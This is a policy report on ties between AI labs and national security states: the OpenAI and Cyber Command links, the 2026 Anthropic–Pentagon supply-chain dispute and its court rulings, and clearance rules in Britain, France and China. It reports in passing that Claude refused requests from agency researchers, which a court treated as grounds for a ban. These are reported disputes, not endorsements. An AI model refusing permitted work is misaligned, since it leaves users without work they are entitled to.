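In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser examined how companies' share prices reacted to news of people moving between the companies and top Pentagon jobs. Shares rose more than the wider market would predict for moves in both directions. This shows that investors expected a benefit, which could have been expertise.

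Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2013) sorted large US companies by whether their directors had ties to the Republican or the Democratic party, then compared the companies' government contracts before and after Republicans won Congress in 1994. Companies with Republican ties gained contracts, and those with Democratic ties lost them. Since the directors' expertise didn't change on election day, the result is fairly good evidence that connections themselves matter. However, the study covers party ties in general, not former intelligence officials, and its data predate the AI industry by decades. It also shows companies gaining from their connections, not the government gaining access to the companies.

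### The Cyber Command contract

OpenAI has since done business with the command that Nakasone used to lead. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (2026) that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to provide the command with "AI platform training". That was 75% more than the $2 million the Pentagon had committed under its better-known 2025 agreement with the company.

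Few people noticed, partly because the main public website for federal spending leaves out this type of agreement. The database that includes it now requires a government login.

The Cyber Command contract was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that its Pentagon agreement wouldn't extend to intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency, so the contract didn't break that promise. But the same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and readers of the announcement might have assumed a wider separation than OpenAI promised.

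OpenAI recruited Cyber Command's former head, Nakasone, and later sold the command training. The contract doesn't show that he helped with the sale or even knew about it, and Poulson gives no evidence that he did. If OpenAI won the contract before February 2026, as seems likely, it would have been illegal for Nakasone to lobby the Pentagon for it. Cyber Command might have wanted the training anyway, because ChatGPT was already widely used.

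OpenAI didn't answer when Poulson asked whether it had taken steps to avoid a conflict of interest. A record showing who competed for the contract and whether Nakasone stayed out of it would be much better evidence than the coincidence.

### Executives in uniform

The Army has a more direct tie to four technology executives, whom it commissioned in June 2025 as part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who advises a newer lab, Thinking Machines.

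In their first year, they advised on munitions supply data, investment in weapons production, and strategies for autonomous systems and countering drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

Unlike a retired general, a reserve officer on duty takes orders from the state, though she still has no general duty to tell the Army her employer's secrets. Most critics worry instead that executives will steer the Army towards their own products. The Army said at the start that the four executives wouldn't make purchasing decisions, but they also wouldn't withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon. MeriTalk reported that Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate in July 2025.

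Conflict-of-interest law generally bars officers from official work on a "particular matter" that affects their employer's finances. In a letter to an Army nominee with ties to the weapons maker Anduril, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that this term's narrow definition leaves some conflicts uncovered. A lab executive could probably advise a general to use language models more widely without breaking the law, even if her company stood to profit.

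OpenAI's link to the unit has weakened. Weil left the company in April 2026, according to Financial Express' *Former OpenAI executive joins $1.34 bn ‘SpaceX competitor’ Sam Altman wanted*. Of the three officers who joined the unit that June, one came from the internet company Cloudflare, one came from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and the third had previously worked at Facebook and Reddit. Driscoll, who swore them in while he was secretary of the Army, was working for OpenAI five months later.

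### Protection against foreign spies

OpenAI justified Nakasone's appointment mainly by the need to protect its training computers, its customers' data and its "sensitive model weights". The argument is reasonable, because few people know more than a former NSA director about how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and he can press for costly security measures that other board members might postpone.

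A former intelligence chief on the board might also know when to involve the government. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI message forum. The company didn't tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, The New York Times reported the next year. A former intelligence chief might have questioned that judgement. But persuading OpenAI to call the FBI would also have given the government more insight into the company, so advice that helps protect a lab can also increase the state's access to it.

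Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, rejected the company's explanation. The day after the announcement, he wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," according to Roytburg (2024). He claimed there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board. That goes too far, since OpenAI clearly needs security advice. But suspicion of the appointment has some basis, because his leaks showed that the NSA had secretly collected data from large technology companies.

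A lab can get a former official's advice without giving him a vote. Anthropic did this by putting Luber on its security council, whose members can't vote on whether to release a model or sign a contract. His NSA job was more narrowly about defence against hackers than Nakasone's. The council may also serve a commercial purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interprets it as a way to secure Anthropic's place in the national security market.

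OpenAI could answer some of the criticism by publishing rules for when Nakasone must recuse himself, such as when the board discusses a sale to the NSA or Cyber Command. Its foundation published Christiano's recusal terms when it appointed him, although they cover only his government work, not his work at OpenAI.

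## Pressure when the government and a lab disagree

Former CIA, NSA and Pentagon leaders were advising Anthropic when it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened both to ban the company as a danger to national security and to force it to work for the military.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had accepted limits on its use of Claude from the start. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision.

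In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left his negotiators little room for an exception.

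Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic thought that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of it than the user intended.

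Michael objected in particular to how exceptions would work. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. He later described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, a commander would have good reason to reject the arrangement.

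When Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models, he meant freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. The military already used Claude through its contractors' platforms, and Anthropic couldn't access those copies. The Pentagon later also complained about the model's behaviour, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. Neither the demand nor the complaint required Anthropic to hand over another copy of the weights.

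### From the deadline to the designations

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

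The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. The government might have been able to use it to make Anthropic keep supplying a model it already sold. Changing the terms of sale would have been harder. Regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of them. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have stretched the act further. Hegseth chose the ban instead, so the courts didn't have to decide whether the act reaches that far.

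The two threats also contradicted each other, since Hegseth could not plausibly believe both that Claude was essential to national security and that it was too dangerous to use. The California court later counted this contradiction against the government.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

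The Pentagon already had a replacement that same day, when OpenAI amended its contract to allow its models on classified networks. Google, xAI and others signed similar agreements by May.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

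### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the second law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
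| Ruling | California court set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that § 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on contract terms, as Anthropic did, is not such an act. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The four-page assessment was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress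 why milder measures wouldn't work, but his letters didn't discuss any.

The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin blocked that order, the president's government-wide ban and the designation. However, she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

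The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without intending harm, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". They held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

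The judges also accepted that the Pentagon needed a complete break with Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they thought it reasonable for Hegseth to avoid the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that their ruling relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had supposedly claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms. The second incident looks weaker in the California record. There, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor. He didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the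 company had no objection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious changes. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers for not paying. Under the majority's reading, the government could call that ability a supply chain risk.

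Both readings are plausible. Congress wrote "adversary" in the first law but "any person" in the second, which supports the majority. However, the words around "manipulate" mostly describe hostile acts, which supports Henderson. If the majority is right, a lab that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests always gives the Pentagon a possible reason to ban it.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the different wording doesn't explain why. Lin emphasised that Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and that they acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The two courts were also judging different measures. The contract term can't explain why a boot maker should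 have to stop using Claude, though the Pentagon might well have dropped Claude over that term alone.

### What remains in force

Since the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ban doesn't cover the rest of the government. Contractors may still struggle to tell what the ban covers, for example whether it applies to accounting software that uses Claude. In October Steptoe noted that the Pentagon still hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

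On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad importance. News coverage up to early December doesn't report a decision. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

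In California, the injunction is now permanent. The government had appealed an earlier, temporary version, but that appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A later article in the National Law Review reported no further action in the case. Public coverage does not make clear whether the government appealed the final judgment within the 60-day limit.

### How much pressure Anthropic faced

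Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. It told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers asked what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

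Within days of Trump's post, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies ordered their staff to stop using Claude, before Anthropic had any chance to respond to the evidence.

The D.C. Circuit was less persuaded by these losses. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban, describing the losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war.

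Investors don't seem to have been put off. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The shares closed that day 17% above the offer price. This shows that Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's business, but not that the original threat was harmless, because Lin had blocked the widest measures in March, within a month of the announcement.

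There is no public evidence that the pressure changed Anthropic's terms. The company had given up its other restrictions during ordinary negotiations, before Hegseth made any threats, and it kept the two bans afterwards. The day after the share listing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He claimed that its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two bans described in both lawsuits. He may have meant the terms for other customers, including weapons makers, but this isn't clear from the article.

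The episode may still have influenced other labs, which have seen what can happen to a lab that refuses. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

### The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. In September, however, Vincent reported that Michael had told reporters the Pentagon made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". Michael probably overstated that reliance, since OpenAI's models were already running on some classified networks. But contractors had built Claude deeply into their military systems, and replacing it took time.

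The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September. On 10 September Michael estimated that 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. In the meantime the military reportedly used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, even though its leaders had called the company a threat. An immediate ban would have hurt the Pentagon's own users.

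This dependence gave Anthropic some leverage, though not the ability to shut its models off. It could have withheld new models or refused to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei instead repeatedly offered to help with the move. That made it harder to portray Anthropic as a saboteur, but it gave up one of the company's few ways to pressure the Pentagon.

Anthropic gained new leverage in April, when it announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. News reports cited by the California court indicated that the NSA had begun using Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Michael himself called the model "a separate national security moment". Officials evidently wanted access to Anthropic's newest work while defending the ban on its older models.

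If the example lab supplies the only model on a classified project and the agency would need six months to replace it, the agency has a strong reason to compromise in a dispute. If two rival models already run on the same network, replacing the lab's model might take only a few weeks, and the lab's threat to withhold its next model would put much less pressure on the agency.

### Each side's best case

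The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Soldiers could die if a model refused an urgent request, and they might not know in advance which requests it would refuse. A ban on buying Claude directly also wouldn't keep it out of software that the Pentagon buys from other companies.

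Anthropic's best argument is that it asked for two limits on its own product, and that the Pentagon had accepted both until late 2025. The company knows more than its customers about where Claude fails. It didn't try to stop the Pentagon from buying another model for the uses it refused, and it offered to help with the switch. In that respect its limits weren't a veto over military policy. It could also point out that a surveillance use may be lawful only because Congress hasn't yet considered what AI makes possible.

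The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and perhaps to keep it out of weapons systems that other companies build. It doesn't justify punishing unrelated businesses, and the government's lawyers didn't defend that order in court. Anthropic's argument has a weakness too, because if each lab sets its own limits on surveillance, Americans' privacy depends on which lab wins the contract. OpenAI, for example, accepted "all lawful purposes" with different safeguards. A law passed by Congress would apply to every supplier, even if the Pentagon changed vendors.

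### Suspending clearances as punishment

The three measures Lin reviewed didn't affect Anthropic's facility clearance or its employees' clearances. The Trump administration had already used clearances against other companies.

On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency and vouched for the security of the 2020 election that Trump lost. The order also suspended the clearances of people at organisations linked to Krebs, and it named his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The suspensions were to last while officials reviewed whether the clearances served the national interest. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. It promised to cooperate with the review and didn't challenge the order in court. Krebs resigned a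 week after the order to fight it himself.

That spring Trump issued similar orders against five law firms that had worked for his opponents or on causes he disliked. The orders suspended the firms' clearances, restricted their access to government buildings and required government contractors to disclose any business with them. One firm, Paul Weiss, promised $40 million of free legal work, and Trump withdrew the order against it. The other four, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, sued. Four different judges permanently blocked the orders against them in May and June 2025. The government appealed.

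These wins are significant because courts usually avoid second-guessing decisions about clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a clearance and left judgements about who can be trusted largely to the executive branch. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell decided that *Egan* didn't protect the government when it suspended a whole firm's clearances without reviewing the individuals. An official who wanted to punish a lab might therefore be safer in court suspending its employees' clearances one at a time, with a separate reason for each.

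The order mainly threatened SentinelOne's reputation. The example lab would be much more exposed because it has 150 cleared employees on its classified project. If the president suspended all their clearances, none of them could continue the work. In a long suspension, the lab could also lose its facility clearance, which depends on the clearances of its three mandatory officials.

The copy of the lab's model in the Secret-level cloud would keep running. If the cloud provider's staff could operate it, the agency might be able to work without interruption, while the lab would lose its only employees who could see what the agency was doing with the model. The lab could sue, as the law firms did, but Perkins Coie waited about eight weeks for its final ruling. During a wait that long, a lab might have to choose between accepting the government's terms and leaving its classified customers without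 support.

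## How Britain, France and China do it

Lawsuits and leaks have revealed a good deal about how the US government deals with its AI labs. Much less is known about how Britain, France and China deal with theirs, although all three also grant security clearances to companies that handle state secrets and restrict foreign ownership of those companies.

### Britain: clearing the site

Britain also uses the term "facility security clearance", but applies it to a site. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) requires one if a supplier keeps material classified SECRET or above on its own premises. A company with several such sites may need several clearances. If a lab's staff see secret material only at government sites, they need vetting, but the lab usually doesn't need a clearance.

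As in the United States, a company can't apply for clearance itself. It needs a sponsor, which can be a government department, a cleared supplier, an allied government or an international organisation such as NATO. The ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre handles clearance, formerly known as "List X", for defence suppliers. It checks the company with other organisations and sends an adviser to review the site. The ministry can't award the contract until the site is cleared, and if the centre refuses clearance, it may not be able to tell the company why.

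The centre's staff return every two years if the site holds SECRET material and every year if it holds TOP SECRET. They repeat the checks whenever the company's ownership or executive board changes.

The British definition of foreign ownership, control or influence closely resembles the American one and also covers powers even if nobody has used them. The standard remedy is much simpler than the five US instruments. At least half of the company's board, or of its UK management board, must be British nationals living in Britain. If the board is split evenly, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The company must also report any foreign acquisition that would bring a holding to 5% or more.

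A lab wholly owned by a foreign company can qualify for a clearance, because a UK management board is enough. The obvious case is Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has belonged to Google since 2014. Outsiders can't find out whether it has a clearance, because that is sensitive government information, which a supplier may share only with British officials and other cleared suppliers. US companies are also barred from advertising their clearances, but the British rule is stricter.

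### Britain: reviewing investments

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* is Britain's counterpart to CFIUS review, but it also applies to British investors. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* list AI as one of 17 sensitive sectors. Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms* explains that a buyer needs approval before its shares or votes in such a company pass 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. A deal completed without approval is void. Companies with a facility clearance fall into another listed sector, so a cleared AI lab would be covered under both.

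Ministers can also call in a smaller stake if it lets the investor materially influence the company's policy. They can do the same with purchases or licences of assets, including software, algorithms and trade secrets. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could similarly stop a British lab from licensing its model weights to a foreign buyer, even if the lab sold no shares.

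During a review, officials can legally require people to hand over relevant information or to attend and give evidence. They are doing this more often, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act*, and the official deadline pauses while they wait for answers. Ministers can then make a final order blocking the deal or attaching conditions. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), they must be satisfied "on the balance of probabilities", the ordinary standard in British civil cases, that there are grounds for the order. Katten, a law firm, lists information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data among the usual conditions.

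One such order gave the government lasting oversight of Vodafone, a British telecoms company. The state-controlled Emirati company e& had bought 14.6% of Vodafone and agreed a strategic relationship that put e&'s chief executive on Vodafone's board. In January 2024 ministers allowed this on condition that Vodafone set up a national security committee to oversee its sensitive work. A Gulf investor in a British AI lab could expect something similar, even with a stake well under 25%. The government has to publish a notice of every final order, according to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), but the notices are short, so it is hard to tell how much Vodafone's committee passes on to officials.

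Ministers rarely go this far. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 15% more than the year before. Ministers called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. They made nine final orders, eight imposing conditions and one blocking a deal. They called in at least one deal linked to AI, but AI isn't among the sectors that Clifford Chance lists for the year's final orders. The government also found 42 possible cases of deals completed without the required approval and fined nobody. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) adds that ministers cleared 44 called-in deals without conditions during the year.

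In March, after a consultation, the UK Government announced in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) that it would narrow the Act's AI sector to companies that create or modify AI systems, leaving out most that only use them. Frontier labs create and modify AI systems, so the change does not affect them. The Act also applies to foreign companies with activities in Britain, so a US lab that develops models in a London office could be covered.

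### France: clearance and the Mistral agreement

In France, a company generally needs a *habilitation*, the counterpart of the US facility clearance, before it can perform a contract that involves defence secrets. The main rules are in a 2021 government instruction known as IGI 1300. For military contracts, the armaments directorate usually decides whether to grant the clearance, after an investigation by the DRSD, the armed forces ministry's security and counterintelligence service. The DRSD also inspects cleared companies, so whatever a French lab shows its inspectors goes straight to an intelligence service. The British centre, by contrast, belongs to the part of the defence ministry that buys equipment.

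Any foreign investor needs the French economy minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field. Investors from outside the European Economic Area also need it to hold more than 25% of the voting rights, or 10% if the company is listed. The companies covered include those that hold defence secrets and those that research AI for sensitive uses. The minister can attach conditions, and did so in about half of the approvals in 2024.

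Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, has substantial foreign shareholders, including several US venture funds. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, bought about 11% and gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML doesn't seem to have needed the minister's approval, because it is a European investor and didn't take control. A US lab with a clearance would have had to report the same stake to DCSA.

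Mistral has worked with the French armed forces since at least March 2025, when it signed a protocol with their AI agency, AMIAD, according to the Ministère des Armées. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making* reports that a three-year framework agreement followed in December. The agreement is open to the armed forces and several public bodies, listed in The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). One is the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads.

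The models will run "on France's own infrastructure", according to a Mistral statement that Marchandon quoted for Reuters. Mistral didn't name a machine in the statement, but an obvious candidate is Asgard, a supercomputer that the ministry acquired for classified AI work. Army Recognition illustrates its article with a picture of Asgard, which is very weak evidence that the models will run there. "France's own infrastructure" could also mean a data centre that a French company runs. Under the agreement, Mistral will fine-tune models as well.

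The French Ministry of Defense both buys Mistral's software and does research with the company. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint work on robotics and embedded systems (computers built into equipment). If that research leads to models running on board vehicles or drones, copies of the weights will have to leave the data centre, which OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon rule out.

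The text of the French agreement doesn't appear to be public, and neither does any confirmation that Mistral has a *habilitation* (security clearance). A company that fine-tunes models for the military would probably need one eventually, but it could start with unclassified data.

### China: the secrecy qualification

China's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) puts the Communist Party in charge of secrecy work. A national secrecy bureau runs the system, with local bureaus down to county level. Under the State Council's implementing regulations (2024), the head of any organisation that handles state secrets has overall responsibility for protecting them.

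In China, a company needs a secrecy qualification to integrate classified computer systems, develop or produce weapons, build secret military facilities, or make, copy, repair or destroy media that hold secrets. An AI lab would most likely need it for integrating classified systems or for weapons work. Employees on classified work must normally be Chinese citizens. The secrecy bureaus carry out inspections, and for weapons work the defence-industry regulator and the military also help decide who qualifies.

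China mostly deals with foreign owners by excluding them. The conditions for weapons work have generally ruled out companies with foreign investors or foreign staff, though the state can make exceptions. A separate security review covers foreign investment of any size in the arms industry, and foreign investment in important information technology if the investor would gain control. Officials can also use the special shares that state bodies hold in some internet companies.

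The best-documented holders of the qualification are state arms makers. CISTEC's *軍事四証制度*, a Japanese guide to the four certificates that Chinese military suppliers may need, lists a missile factory, a navigation institute and a developer of electromagnetic shielding as examples at the highest grade. The guide seems to date from about 2014, before today's AI labs existed. Other companies evidently apply too, since a Beijing association for civil-military cooperation published a standard for consultants who help with applications (北京市军民融合协同创新协会's *武器装备科研生产单位保密资格认定咨询服务规范* (2022)).

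Some Chinese AI developers have reportedly supplied the country's military, but the evidence varies in quality. It is fairly direct for 4Paradigm, a Beijing AI company. Georgetown University researchers who studied Chinese procurement records found a contract for the company to provide software for battalion-level command decisions. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, which develops language models, and accused it of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

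In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of China's military and its suppliers. Reuters couldn't verify the figure. Even if it is right, many of the entries may describe buyers who wanted to run DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

It isn't publicly known whether DeepSeek or Zhipu has the secrecy qualification. Zhipu might find it hard to get the qualification for weapons work because a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company invested in Zhipu in 2024.

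### The example lab in each country

Suppose the example lab were a local company in each country, with its 150 employees doing classified work at a partner's site and the Gulf fund holding either 6% or 25%.

| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need a clearance? | Probably not, as it stores nothing secret itself | Probably, because its staff see secrets | Yes, if it helps develop weapons or integrates classified systems |
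| Who would inspect it? | Nobody routinely, unless it gets a clearance | The DRSD | A secrecy bureau |
| The fund's 6% | No compulsory filing | No approval needed | Could disqualify the lab from weapons work |
| The fund's 25% | No compulsory filing at exactly 25%, but ministers could call it in | Approval needed once the fund passes 25% | Would very likely disqualify it |

British officials would learn the least about this lab because its arrangement keeps it entirely outside the UK clearance system. The same arrangement would not keep it out of the US system.

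### Who could end up with the weights

The British rules are unusually direct about who owns what a supplier produces. Departments "remain the owners" of classified assets that suppliers generate under their contracts, so a radar adapter trained on Secret reports would apparently belong to the department. But this is a security policy, and the contract might still divide the copyright differently. The supplier's claim to its original weights looks safer, because the standard conditions for less sensitive contracts, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026), let suppliers freely use documents they produced outside the contract. Suppliers can't use the ministry's classified material for anything but the contract, which presumably rules out training a commercial model on it.

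Each British contract that involves sensitive work also comes with a letter listing which parts are classified and at what level. The ministry gives the example of a radio transmitter that isn't secret but operates on a secret frequency. Only the components that reveal the frequency need protection before assembly, but the whole transmitter is SECRET once assembled. The same reasoning would apply to an adapter and the model it is merged into. A British lab must accept the letter in writing before work begins and can question any classification in it, including that of a merged model.

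Of the three governments, France's is the most likely to hold a frontier lab's weights under a publicly announced contract. If the ministry owns and runs the machines, Mistral is in much the same position as OpenAI at Los Alamos. But Mistral gives up less than OpenAI would, because it already publishes the weights of many of its models. The ministry's copies matter only for the models Mistral keeps private and the versions it fine-tunes for the military.

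Chinese law gives officials more room to classify a model because its definition of a state secret lacks the US ownership condition. A matter need only concern national security and interests, have gone through the legal procedure and be restricted to certain people for a time. Under the secrecy bureau's classification rules (国家保密局, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, 2025), secrets that arise from carrying out classified work are classified derivatively. This provision could easily cover a fine-tuned model, although the rules also tell officials to classify as little as possible.

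Chinese inspectors can also do more than US inspectors once inside. The 2024 law lets them register and hold equipment and documents, and run technical tests, during inspections and investigations. The US rule mentions no power to take files. An inspector could therefore take a disk containing model weights from a Chinese lab with a clear legal basis. There is no public evidence that this has happened to an AI developer, and there would be little point in taking weights that DeepSeek has already published.

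Of the three, Britain would find it hardest to get the weights of its leading lab's best models. Google DeepMind is owned by an American company and doesn't publish Gemini's weights. In September 2025 the defence ministry agreed to pay Google £400 million for a cloud cut off from the internet. Google can supply Gemini on such systems, but it isn't publicly clear whether the ministry has asked for it, or who would control access to the model.
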